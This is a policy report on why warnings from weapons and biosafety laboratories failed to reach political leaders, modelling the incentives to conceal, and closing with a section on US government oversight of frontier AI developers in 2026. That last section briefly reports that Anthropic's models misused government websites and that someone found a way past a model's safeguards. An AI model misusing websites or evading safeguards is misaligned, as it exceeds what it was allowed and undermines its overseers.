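The committee depended on Basson for almost everything it knew. In its *Special Investigation into Project Coast*, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the abuses of the apartheid years, found that he alone understood and coordinated the whole programme. The scientists knew only what their own tasks required, and some received warnings, including death threats, not to step out of line. The money passed through a network of companies that was very hard for outsiders to trace. Basson also travelled widely to gather information and make deals, so the generals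 had few other sources on what foreign programmes were doing or what supplies should cost. He apparently reported at various times to the surgeon general, the head of special forces, the defence minister and several others, and each could assume that someone else was checking.

Knobel admitted he did not understand the medical and chemical side of the programme. The other generals relied on his judgement because he was the military's most senior doctor. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the military command "grossly negligent" for spending large sums on work it made no effort to understand.

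But the committee's ignorance explains only part of what happened. Its members knew that the front companies were making large amounts of ecstasy and mandrax (a sedative sold as a street drug), supposedly for crowd control, and did not ask why. As late as 1992, the committee also approved Basson's trips to Croatia to buy another 500 kilograms of mandrax's active ingredient. Knobel knew that people under his command were producing murder weapons, but when others raised concerns with him, he refused to address them, saying the matter was outside his authority. The Commission could not decide whether Basson had ignored the committee or its members had been complicit. The evidence suggests that Knobel, at least, knew enough to intervene.

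The generals could also have found someone to explain the science. The Commission's investigators could not understand the laboratories' research papers at first, but they made sense of them within months with advice from Peter Folb, a professor of pharmacology at the University of Cape Town. The committee had more than a decade to clear an independent scientist to advise it.

It is less certain what the country's political leaders knew. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, and in late 1992 he had General Pierre Steyn investigate the military's secret units. Burgess and Purkitt treat Steyn's report as part of the winding down of Project Coast. The report included an allegation that Basson had offered an operative mandrax tablets to carry out an operation. De Klerk therefore probably had some warning about Basson by around the end of 1992, more than eleven years after the programme began,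 but this does not establish that he knew what the laboratories were making. In January 1993, Knobel advised the defence minister to conceal a new type of tear gas from the authorities of the Chemical Weapons Convention and to continue the research in secret. So at least one minister was being told about the programme by then.

The British and American governments already knew that the programme existed, and by the end of 1993 they had raised their concerns with South Africa. Basson and Knobel later alleged that the two governments did not want the programme to pass to the African National Congress, which won the election of April 1994.

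Knobel, who had been responsible for the laboratories, and an official of the new government's intelligence agency gave the Commission its first briefing in 1996. They said South Africa's programme had been defensive and no longer existed. The Commission had little with which to check this account until January 1997, when the authorities arrested Basson and seized four trunks of documents. Prosecutors and the intelligence agency then persuaded the Commission to postpone questioning Basson, partly to protect the criminal case against him. The Commission's full investigation began only in February 1998, with four months left for the work.

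Two weeks before the public hearing that June, the government asked the Commission to hold it in private. Officials feared that witnesses would reveal how to make weapons or embarrass countries that had helped the programme. The Commission refused, but allowed a government lawyer to attend and object to dangerous disclosures. Basson testified on 31 July, as the Commission's mandate to hold such hearings was running out, and his lawyers' objections took up much of the time.

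The documents and witnesses revealed the programme's general character, but the Truth and Reconciliation Commission never found out what happened to 1,000 kilograms of mandrax's active ingredient. Knobel had agreed to the destruction of records about the programme's activities and finances. The Commission later called for a judicial inquiry into several matters, including whether the drugs had reached the streets. A South African court acquitted Basson of the criminal charges in 2002.

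### Two accidents at the CDC

In the summer of 2014 the CDC, the main US public health agency, had to explain two accidents in its Atlanta laboratories. Staff reported the first on the day they discovered it.

On 5 June a scientist treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals that were supposed to kill them. A test the next day showed no growth, so over the following week the scientist moved the material to laboratories with weaker protection. The scientist meant to sterilise and throw away the test plates, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June a colleague took them out and found anthrax growing on one. The CDC (2014) acknowledged that staff would never have discovered the mistake if the door had opened easily.

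The laboratory immediately told the CDC's internal safety official and the federal regulators. The CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 staff, then told about half of them on 30 June that they could stop, according to CDC director Thomas Frieden's testimony to Congress, *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*. Nobody fell ill, and later experiments suggested that the laboratory's treatment of the material that left the room had probably killed the bacteria in it. But scientists who worked nearby first learned of the danger when they saw colleagues closing and cleaning the laboratories.

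The same laboratory had mistakenly sent live anthrax to two outside laboratories in 2006. It then added checks, but only for DNA extracted from dangerous bacteria, and the 2014 experiment used a different kind of extract.

The influenza accident happened earlier, on 17 January 2014, but came to light later. A CDC scientist was growing two strains of bird flu in the same laboratory, a mild one and H5N1, which can kill both poultry and people. Some H5N1 got into the mild sample. The scientist described a careful procedure that would have taken at least an hour and a half, but door and freezer records showed only 51 minutes between collecting the viruses and leaving. There were no notes of the work, and nearly six months later the scientist could not remember the details.

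On 12 March the CDC sent some of the contaminated virus to an Agriculture Department poultry laboratory in Georgia. Chickens there died from what should have been a mild infection, and the laboratory found H5N1 in the sample. It told the CDC team on 23 May, and the team confirmed the result that day. The CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) shows how the news spread from there.

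| Who learned of the contamination | Date in 2014 | Delay after the team leader knew |
|---|---|---|
| The team leader at the CDC | 23 May | None |
| The branch chief, and a second CDC team that was using the virus | 23 June | 31 days |
| The director of the influenza division | 2 July | 40 days |
| The division's lead scientist for the most tightly regulated germs | 7 July | 45 days |
| The CDC's safety official, federal regulators and the CDC's senior leaders | 9 July | 47 days |

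The longest delay was at the first step, where the team leader thought no report was necessary because the virus had never left a high-containment laboratory, and was mainly embarrassed about having wasted a colleague's time and money. The branch chief found out only because the second team got strange results and asked what was wrong with its sample. The chief then focused on finding out who else had the virus. The division director wanted more information before deciding whether the accident was reportable, and waited until everyone involved could attend a meeting.

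The CDC concluded that the team leader's delay did not appear deliberate. It blamed poor judgement and unclear rules, since the guidance on reporting did not mention a shipment like this one. The staff had all taken online training with practice scenarios, but none resembled the accident. The CDC was describing its own failure, but it criticised the people involved quite harshly, and the sequence of dates supports its account. Someone planning a cover-up would probably not have left the Agriculture Department's laboratory free to tell anyone.

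The delay could still have hurt people. The second team kept working with the contaminated virus for a month without knowing what it was, and the first team had planned to send some to a children's research hospital. Both CDC teams happened to be using strong enough containment, and there were no known infections.

According to *CDC director kept in the dark after deadly avian flu strain*, Frieden told reporters that this accident distressed him the most of the recent ones, partly because he had heard about it less than 48 hours earlier. He told a congressional subcommittee about it on 16 July, within about a week of hearing about it himself but nearly eight weeks after the team leader had.

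### Live anthrax from Dugway

The laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, could not report an accident because it did not know one was happening. It produced anthrax spores, treated them to kill them, and sent them to other laboratories for research on defence against biological attack. In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland tested a delivery and found that some of the spores were alive.

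Dugway had been making the same mistake since 2004. By the final count, it had sent 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors, according to GAO. The U.S. Army found that the recipients were in all 50 states, Washington, D.C., three US territories and nine foreign countries. In July 2015, two months after the discovery, the Pentagon had still put the number of laboratories at 86, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*.

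Unlike the release at Sverdlovsk, the shipments made nobody ill. Doctors gave antibiotics to 31 laboratory workers as a precaution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

The Pentagon's first review found no single cause. The staff appeared to have followed their written procedures, Inside Defense reported, but those procedures did not reliably kill all the spores, detect survivors or prevent treated samples from being contaminated again. When investigators retested the batches in the laboratory's stock, more than half contained live anthrax. Bob Work, the deputy defense secretary, called this "a massive institutional failure", according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD’s Live Anthrax Incident ‘Will Never Happen Again’* (2015).

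Dugway's staff tested their batches before sending them out. Batches that passed looked safe to the staff and to anyone who read the paperwork, so even honest reports from the laboratory would have led the Army to believe that all was well. An inspector who checked only whether the staff followed the rules would probably have reached the same conclusion. Somebody had to retest a supposedly dead sample by a better method to find the problem, as the Maryland laboratory in effect did. The other recipients probably had little reason to test material they had been assured was dead. Hundreds of live shipments went out over about eleven years before one exposed the problem.

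A later Army investigation was harder on Dugway's managers. It described a "culture of complacency" and recommended that the Army secretary consider disciplining a dozen current and former employees, Federal News Network reported. PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* reported that one former commander had played down earlier incidents and deflected blame for them. Otherwise, those incidents might have led the Army to examine the laboratory more closely. But the investigators could not conclusively link the managers' failures to the live shipments, so it would go too far to say that Dugway hid the problem.

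Independent inspection was also weak. The Defense Department's Inspector General found that inspectors had visited the military's high-risk biological laboratories irregularly or not at all. Managers had left serious deficiencies uncorrected, and no single office was responsible for coordinating the fixes.

### What laboratories have to report

At a hearing in 2007, Representative Stupak complained that nobody in the federal government knew how many high-containment laboratories existed, though his claim was not the result of a survey. Secrecy News noted that the anthrax in the 2001 letter attacks had apparently come from an American military laboratory doing defensive research, and that such research had continued to expand since then.

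The government more closely monitors laboratories that hold "select agents", the germs and toxins it lists as most dangerous. These laboratories must register. According to the CDC's 2014 account of the regulations, they must also notify the CDC or the Agriculture Department immediately when they discover a theft, loss or release, and file a written report within seven days. A release means that a worker was exposed or the material escaped the main containment barriers. The influenza team leader relied on this definition, and the CDC asked the regulators to explain more clearly how laboratories should report an unauthorised transfer.

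For laboratory accidents more broadly, the manual that GAO described in 2026 is still only guidance. Following its advice to decide in advance whom to tell about an accident might have saved the influenza division several weeks.

Under the select agent rule, a laboratory's duty to report a problem begins when it discovers the problem. Dugway discovered nothing for eleven years, so it had nothing to report. The rule also requires laboratories to tell the regulators, not political leaders. When the CDC's own laboratories have an accident, one of those regulators is a division of the CDC, although Agriculture Department inspectors investigated both 2014 accidents.

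## Which reporting structures and incentives failed?

Across the Soviet, American, British and South African cases, people at nearly every step between the laboratory and the head of government did not pass on bad news. Political leaders learned some of it within days, but some only after about thirty years.

| Case | Where the news stopped | Which situation | Time until political leaders knew | Who brought it out |
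|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Between ministers and the outside world | Leaders knew and hid it | None for the ministers in charge; Gorbachev very likely knew by November 1986 | A defector, through Britain and the US |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | Probably Compound 19, then the army and KGB | Laboratory hid it, then leaders did | Unclear, perhaps weeks | Yeltsin and Meselson's team, after the Soviet collapse |
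| Chernobyl control rods, 1983 | Between the designer, the stations and the regulator | Supervising body filtered it | Unclear, perhaps three years | Foreign analysts, then a Soviet commission |
| Chernobyl casualties, 1986 | The Politburo | Leaders knew and hid it | Days | A journalist in parliament who copied the minutes |
| Savannah River incidents | The government's regional office | Supervising body filtered it | Up to 31 years | A leaked list and a Senate committee |
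| Unsafe US nuclear weapons | Officials in two departments | Supervising body filtered it | Over 14 years | Sandia's engineers, through a senator |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | The prime minister | Leader knew and hid the details | About three weeks for the full report | The thirty-year rule on official papers |
| CIA shellfish toxin | A branch chief and one other officer | Laboratory hid it | About five years | A search under a new CIA director |
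| Project Coast | Basson, and generals who did not ask | Laboratory hid it and supervisors let it | Probably over 11 years for the president | Police, prosecutors and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission |
| CDC influenza, 2014 | The team leader | None fits well | Nearly eight weeks for Congress | A second CDC team with strange results |
| Dugway anthrax | Nobody noticed | Laboratory did not know | About 11 years | A commercial laboratory in Maryland |

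Dugway is the only clear case of a laboratory that did not know. Sverdlovsk is a case of concealment by the laboratory only if Meselson is right about the general at Compound 19, and Project Coast could equally be classed as a failure of the generals who supervised it. The CDC's influenza accident doesn't fit any of the four situations, because the team leader knew what was in the sample and told nobody higher up for a month, but apparently thought there was nothing to report.

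### Losing information without hiding it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of loss structural secrecy. She means that an organisation's structure can conceal how serious a problem is from the people who oversee it, even if nobody intends that. She developed the idea by studying NASA, which lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard.

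Vaughan's chapter in a NASA history (2006) traces the problem from the engineers upward. On the second shuttle flight, a seal in one of the booster rockets eroded, which the design did not allow. Engineers studied the erosion, calculated that the seal could withstand more, and accepted the damage. That decision became the precedent for the next one. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less, so the engineers thought they understood the cause. After enough flights, erosion seemed normal. Foam loss from Columbia's fuel tank had a similar history, though in that case no worried engineers had left a trail of memos.

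By the time news of the problem with the seals reached the top of NASA's hierarchy, it had become a finding that the risk was acceptable. NASA's four-level review before each launch was open to all and meant to be adversarial, but the reviewers depended on the project engineers' own analysis. Safety staff heard about a problem only if the engineers had classed it as serious. On the night before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold weather forecast, and worried engineers recommended waiting. Managers asked them to prove that flying was unsafe, reversing the usual requirement to prove that it was safe. No safety representative knew the discussion was happening.

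In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan concluded that the launch was a terrible mistake, not misconduct. The presidential commission on Challenger had put more weight on individuals, especially managers who liked to solve problems internally rather than report them to their superiors. The best evidence for Vaughan's view is that NASA changed its rules and brought astronauts into management, yet much the same thing happened with Columbia 17 years later. This isn't a clean test, because NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority the commission had asked for.

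The influenza accident fits Vaughan's idea well, and so does much of what happened at Savannah River. But two CIA officers agreed to keep a banned poison and tell nobody, and Soviet ministers drafted denials. Calling either of those structural would be far too lenient. The idea is also a convenient defence for an official who buried a report and would prefer to say that the organisation lost it.

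### Who judged the work

At Savannah River, the Energy Department wanted tritium and also decided whether making it was safe. The Soviet army's 15th Directorate funded and supervised the biological weapons programme and was also its customer. NASA's safety offices were funded by the activities they were supposed to check. The Soviet nuclear regulator was a separate body, but it was too weak to resist demands for electricity. The designers of the RBMK reactor had already found the fault in its control rods. Independent reviewers might have found the reactor's faults too, as the IAEA group thought they "surely" would have, but they would have been more useful for insisting that somebody fix the control rods.

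Two cases count against blaming everything on this arrangement. The American government did divide responsibility for nuclear weapons between two departments, and each could leave the problem to the other. William Penney, who investigated the Windscale fire, had led the design of the bomb that the site's reactors made plutonium for. He had reason to go easy on the site but wrote a frank report.

### A single channel to the top

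In three cases, leaders had no second source to compare with the first. When Gorbachev wanted to know about biological weapons in May 1990, he asked Zaikov, who ran the industry that made them. Moscow's first account of Chernobyl came from the station's director through one Central Committee secretary. Helms relied on two trusted men to tell him that the CIA's toxins were gone.

More channels would not necessarily have kept leaders better informed, since several of the programmes already had plenty. Basson had several superiors, but they all got their information from him. Savannah River had a field office, safety representatives from headquarters and an outside advisory committee, but all three depended on somebody at the plant to tell them what had happened. According to Peach, one member of the committee later asked why nobody from the department had been in the control room for the restart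 of P-reactor, since the restart was unusual and the reactors were already under scrutiny.

Sandia's engineers had sound evidence and briefed about 5,000 people, but their warning took more than fourteen years to reach an energy secretary. It was delayed because the few people with power over the weapons had reasons not to pass it on.

### Secrets kept from the overseers

Compartmentation is meant to keep secrets from enemies, but it also kept them from people whose job was to supervise or give orders. The CIA's shellfish toxin allows an unusually direct comparison, because Nixon's order applied to both the Defense Department and the CIA. Dr Schantz, who had worked on the Defense Department's side, told the Church Committee that he had seen essentially the same order spelled out and had no doubt that it covered shellfish toxin. At the CIA, the written instruction was too secret to show to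 the staff who had to obey it. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported that Gordon, the CIA chemist who had the toxin, maintained that he never received an order to destroy it.

The Soviet Defence Ministry kept Soviet diplomats ignorant in much the same way. In the United States, the armed services stopped telling weapon designers about accidents.

But some of the worst failures involved information that was barely secret. The chief designer of the RBMK reactor told every station that had one about the control rods. Anyone could buy Du Pont's report on the 1970 melting accident for three dollars. No secrecy rule would have stopped the leader of the CDC's influenza team from picking up the telephone. Secrecy makes oversight harder, but people with authority may not read a document even when it isn't secret.

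### Supervisors who could not follow the science

Supervisors in two programmes could judge the work only by how confident the laboratory's staff seemed. The safety branch at Savannah River admitted that it couldn't check Du Pont's explanation of the failed restart, but approved it anyway. South Africa's generals approved budgets for chemistry they did not understand.

But supervisors who understood the science were not always better. Don Cotter had been a manager at Sandia before he went to the Pentagon, so he understood the argument about burned circuit boards, but it made him furious. Meselson knew far more biology than most of the officials who discussed Sverdlovsk, but for years he leaned towards the wrong answer because Soviet doctors had chosen what he saw. NASA's reviewers were engineers, but their expertise was not enough either. Expert supervisors still need raw evidence and some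 willingness to hear bad news.

### Near misses and the duty to report them

The best measurement of any step in these reporting chains comes from a GAO audit of the Savannah River plant. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) found that the plant had reported only 39% of its significant reactor events to the Energy Department's headquarters. The plant was required to report them, but the rules did not say clearly which events counted, and staff left out those they personally thought insignificant or of no interest to other sites. The department also had no written procedure for checking whether the contractor's internal reports covered the right things. GAO records that at the end of 1990 the Savannah River office began requiring government staff to help review the contractor's reports.

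Those same reactors had as many as 43 unplanned shutdowns a year, according to an Energy Department official's report described in Physics Today, so there were plenty of warning signs to report. The CDC's influenza team leader also relied on a personal reading of the rules, which their wording probably allowed. A stricter duty to report near misses would not have helped at Dugway, because the staff did not know they were having any.

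Reporting everything can also make serious problems harder to notice. The presidential commission found that NASA's list of critical items had become so long that each problem on it seemed less serious. Du Pont's defenders could say something similar about Savannah River, since the plant sent the government daily, monthly and six-monthly reports. A regional official may have learned less from all those reports than from a single alarming letter.

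### What a laboratory loses by reporting

Reporting a problem in a state laboratory often means missing a production target. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, recounts that Chernobyl's Reactor 4 started up before the end of 1983 to meet an energy production deadline, and that the station skipped some commissioning tests. It also describes a 1986 Kremlin meeting about another nuclear plant, where a construction chief told ministers that their deadline was unrealistic. After being reprimanded, he reportedly muttered, "We lie and teach others to lie." A Soviet writer recorded the episode because it was so unusual for someone to challenge a deadline this way.

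Political leaders set many of these targets themselves. According to Vaughan, decisions in the White House and Congress left NASA with ambitious goals and too little money, and the resulting pressure reached the engineers looking at damaged seals. The government wanted to hear about accidents at Savannah River, but it also needed the tritium made there. At the Pentagon, budgets discouraged refitting old bombs because the money would have come out of the funds for new ones.

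The influence of career concerns and fear is harder to document, because people seldom write down that they kept quiet to protect themselves. But Sandia's president softened his last letter to preserve good relations, and some of Basson's scientists received death threats. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986), taken by Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev in July 1986, record Gorbachev recalling a 1979 debate about building nuclear stations in densely populated areas and complaining that "they gagged Academician Dollezhal", a leading reactor designer. A shift engineer was unlikely to raise a concern if an eminent academician couldn't do so safely.

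Some motives had nothing to do with money or fear. One explanation Time reported for why the CIA's toxin was kept is that extracting it from shellfish had taken so much work that its keepers "simply couldn't bear to see" it destroyed.

Leaders had their own reasons not to ask what their laboratories were doing. The Fowler letter angered officials partly because it took away their deniability. Knobel refused to deal with murder weapons that people under his command were making. Congress also shares the blame. Peach reminded it in 1988 that GAO had produced more than 30 reports and testimonies on the nuclear weapons complex in recent years, many of which identified serious safety concerns. Legislators had not heard about Ridgely's thirty incidents, but they had enough warning to investigate.

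### When hiding is cheaper

The economists Kaplow and Shavell studied a simpler version of the laboratory's choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They added self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch only some offenders, and found two advantages. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

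Much of the behaviour in state laboratories follows from a stripped-down form of this model. Let $R$ be everything the laboratory loses by reporting an accident, $q$ the chance that somebody discovers the accident if the laboratory hides it, and $P$ the penalty if that happens. A laboratory that cares only about its own losses reports when

$$R < qP.$$

Suppose that reporting costs 10, the penalty is 100, and the chance of discovery is 5%. Hiding costs 5 on average, which is half the cost of reporting, so the laboratory hides the accident. Any one of three changes would reverse the decision:

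- The chance of discovery rises above 10%.
- The penalty for hiding rises above 200.
- The cost of reporting falls below 5.

If the government could reduce the laboratory's loss from reporting to just under 5, it would hear about the accident, and the laboratory would still lose almost as much from an accident as before. But the government controls only part of that loss. It can waive a fine, but the laboratory still has to close the reactor and will miss its tritium target.

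Heavier penalties for concealing incidents would have a limited deterrent effect, although they seem the easiest change to make because they need only a new law. A director can lose only one job, and may have retired long before the concealment is discovered. The Savannah River incidents took up to 31 years to reach Congress. For a director who expects to leave in five years, the chance of being punished for concealing an incident is much lower than the chance that it eventually comes out.

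Punishing accidents more harshly can lead laboratories to hide them. Suppose a laboratory that hides an accident has a 20% chance of being caught and would lose 100 if it were. Hiding has an expected cost of 20 and reporting costs 10, so the laboratory reports. Then a minister adds a fine of 20 for any accident, however it comes to light. Reporting now costs 30 and hiding 24 (20% of 120), so the laboratory starts hiding its accidents. The fine adds its full amount to the cost of reporting but only a fifth of that to the expected cost of hiding. In this example, any fine above 12.5 makes hiding cheaper than reporting. The minister would then see fewer reported accidents and might well conclude that the fine was working.

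Hiding one accident also makes it harder to be honest later. In the original example, a laboratory that hid an accident last year and confesses now would lose 110 in all, from reporting the accident and from the penalty for its earlier silence. It would still lose 5 by staying quiet. The Soviet defence minister made essentially this argument in January 1990, when he objected that a little openness about Sverdlovsk would contradict everything the government had said before.

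The model fits the CIA's toxin and the Soviet denials better than it fits the influenza team leader, who doesn't seem to have weighed anything up. It doesn't apply to Dugway, where there was no decision to make. The penalties were reversed for Soviet weapons scientists, because the state punished people for telling the truth. Some people report even when every term in the inequality is against them, as Peurifoy did for more than fifteen years, though he got little for it but trouble.

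### Why four careful people are not enough

If each of four handovers independently passes on 80% of bad news, about 41% reaches the top ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). At Savannah River, news of 39% of significant events reached headquarters in Washington, which was not the end of the chain. If that news had to go from the plant to the field office and then to Washington, and both steps passed on the same share, that share was about 62%.

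In practice, the steps in a reporting chain are not independent. The same production target puts pressure on both the operator and the official who reads the operator's report. Staff learn what their superiors want to hear and stop reporting anything else. Sometimes the same person works at two steps. At Sandia, Cotter withdrew a colleague's paper on weapon safety, and later ran the Pentagon committee that would have to act on the laboratory's warnings.

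It also matters whether the news is embarrassing. If half of all events are routine and every official passes them on, but each official passes on only 60% of the embarrassing half, the average at each step is still 80% across all events. After four steps, about 56% of all events reach the top, up from 41%, but only 13% of the embarrassing ones do ($0.6^4 \approx 0.13$). The minister would receive a steady flow of honest reports about small matters and have little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

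A second reporting chain with its own sources would help a good deal. If two independent chains each deliver the information 41% of the time, at least one of them delivers it about 65% of the time. Basson's several superiors did not get this benefit, because every chain started with him.

### Is concealment a disease of dictatorships?

Four of the eleven cases, including those with the most elaborate lies, are Soviet. The KGB confiscated medical records in Sverdlovsk, and the government blamed bad meat for more than a decade. The National Security Archive has published a record of the Politburo's debate on Chernobyl, in which one speaker complained about "smartypants" who imagined that they knew everything. Gorbachev answered that "we live in a democratic society" and people could express their opinions. Legasov told the same meeting that the RBMK fell short of international standards, but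 in Vienna that August he put most of the blame on the operators.

No government in the American or British cases invented a cause of death and kept to it for years. This supports the claim that dictatorships lie to the public more boldly and for longer than democracies do.

The longest delays before political leaders knew were in the United States, despite its free press and regular elections. They covered thirty years of reactor incidents, fourteen years of unheeded warnings about nuclear weapons and five years of a poison being kept in a storeroom. These cases don't support the claim that democratic leaders know what their laboratories are doing. Soviet leaders were often better informed. The Politburo had casualty figures from Chernobyl within days. The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) records that it also had a government commission's report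 on the causes by 3 July 1986, less than ten weeks after the explosion. In Britain, Macmillan was equally well informed about Windscale, and he too kept the details from people who could have used them.

The comparison is a little unfair to the democracies, because they eventually open their archives, while a dictatorship that is still in power and has kept its files secret would add almost nothing to a list like this one.

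Democracies also close their weapons laboratories to reporters and voters, so the political system made much more difference after news got out than before. Congress held a hearing the day after Alvarez obtained the list from Savannah River, and the Senate held public hearings on the CIA's toxin within about four months of its discovery. In Moscow, an elected member of parliament still had to copy the Chernobyl minutes in secret more than five years after the accident.

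### How the truth came out

News of the CDC's influenza accident eventually reached the top through the ordinary reporting chain, but only after another team asked what was wrong with its virus. In most of the other cases, the truth came out because somebody bypassed the chain or had evidence that did not depend on it.

Often that evidence was physical. The Maryland laboratory grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. CIA investigators opened a vault and found toxin that people familiar with the project believed the agency had destroyed. In Sverdlovsk, Meselson's team had gravestones and the addresses of the dead. Foreign analysts discovered the problem with Chernobyl's control rods because they had numbers they could put into their own models. The Soviet government then made safety upgrades to every RBMK reactor. A former official of the Soviet regulator told Nuclear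 Engineering International that these upgrades suggested the official account of the accident was false. One of the regulator's own inspectors, Alexander Yadrikhinsky, later blamed the designers for flagrant violations of the safety rules.

A change of power helped in several cases. Yeltsin had less reason than his predecessors to protect the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk, although he was not a neutral witness. Colby had not given the assurances about toxins that Helms had accepted. South Africa's new government arrested Basson but also tried to keep the hearings private.

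The two longest American delays both ended through Senator John Glenn. He chaired the committee that exposed the incidents at Savannah River in September 1988. When Peurifoy met him for half an hour at Sandia the following April, Glenn had already spent months learning how little the Energy Department's leaders knew about their own plants. That may be why he took Peurifoy's warning straight to the energy secretary, when many officials before him had asked for another study.

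## What can governments see inside frontier AI developers today?

Frontier AI developers are private companies, and governments learn about their unreleased models mainly from them. Several laws now require developers to disclose some of this information. But no American or European law provides for inspectors stationed inside a developer, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has at American nuclear power plants. Some of the best access that governments had in December 2026 depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

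### Testing by invitation in Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a way for developers to show the government new models that might be dangerous hacking tools. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, decides whether it is capable enough to count. If it is, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

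Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers only cybersecurity and that participation is voluntary for companies. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it by 10 September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as open which models the framework covered and who had access to the text.

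The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a company that joins the framework may have to answer probing questions about how it built and trained a model and what its own safety testers found. The framework could therefore show officials a good deal, but the paper warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

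The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The government is also a customer. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff. The Energy Department had a similar conflict of interest over tritium at Savannah River. The NSA's conflict is probably milder, because it defends government networks and so has its own reasons to look hard for hacking risks, though it has less reason to look for other dangers.

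In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force announced that companies must report incidents immediately. Its leaders said in a statement that the "notification and remediation process is not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

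The statement did not name a law that creates this duty, define an incident, or set a penalty for failing to report one. Companies therefore have to judge for themselves what to report. Du Pont's staff at Savannah River were formally required to report incidents under a similarly vague definition, and news of only 39% of the significant events reached Washington. AI companies may report a larger share, because the White House has shown that it can hurt them in other ways.

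### Is it a licence?

The executive order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

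The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licence, because officials now decide which models can go on sale, when, and to whom. The centre is a progressive think tank critical of Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes much the same argument. Lawyers can answer that an executive order can't create a licensing system by itself. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration would need a statute, existing or new, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without one.

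Both sides can be right. The order creates no licence, but the export controls, which rest on different legal powers, had much the same effect on Anthropic as a licence would have. OpenAI then had good reason to treat a request as closer to an instruction.

The dispute is mostly about who may stop a release, rather than what officials know. In June the government stopped a release without learning much through its own testing. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone had found a way past the model's safeguards. It was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold. This was what McCubbins and Schwartz, writing about legislatures, called fire-alarm oversight, and it depended on another company having access to a model already on sale.

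The episode could make companies more or less open. A developer that fears a sudden ban has a reason to show officials its next model early. But a ban also raises the cost of reporting, which was $R$ in the simple model of a laboratory's choice. If an honest report of a dangerous ability might cost a company several weeks of sales, its managers have a reason to describe the ability cautiously or test for it less thoroughly. Published criteria for restricting a model would reduce this problem, because the company could predict what its report would cost.

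### A small testing centre moves closer to the president

The federal government's specialist body for testing AI is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had earlier signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier AI developer or require anyone to publish the test results.

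According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

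Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Neither account shows that anyone has changed the centre's findings. Critics worry that someone might change them to please the technology industry or the president. Supporters think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money.

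A shorter reporting chain does have advantages. Officials below the energy secretary held up the Sandia engineers' warning for more than fourteen years. If CAISSI's testers can report a bad result directly to the White House, fewer people can delay or lose it.

But Congress is also accountable for what the government does about AI, and it learns nothing from an informal conversation at the White House. As long as the centre published its findings, a senator or an outside scientist could compare them with a company's claims. An informal report may not even leave a dated record of who knew what.

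### What the states require

The main American laws on frontier AI developers come from three states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The table compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act and the code of practice that explains how to comply with it.

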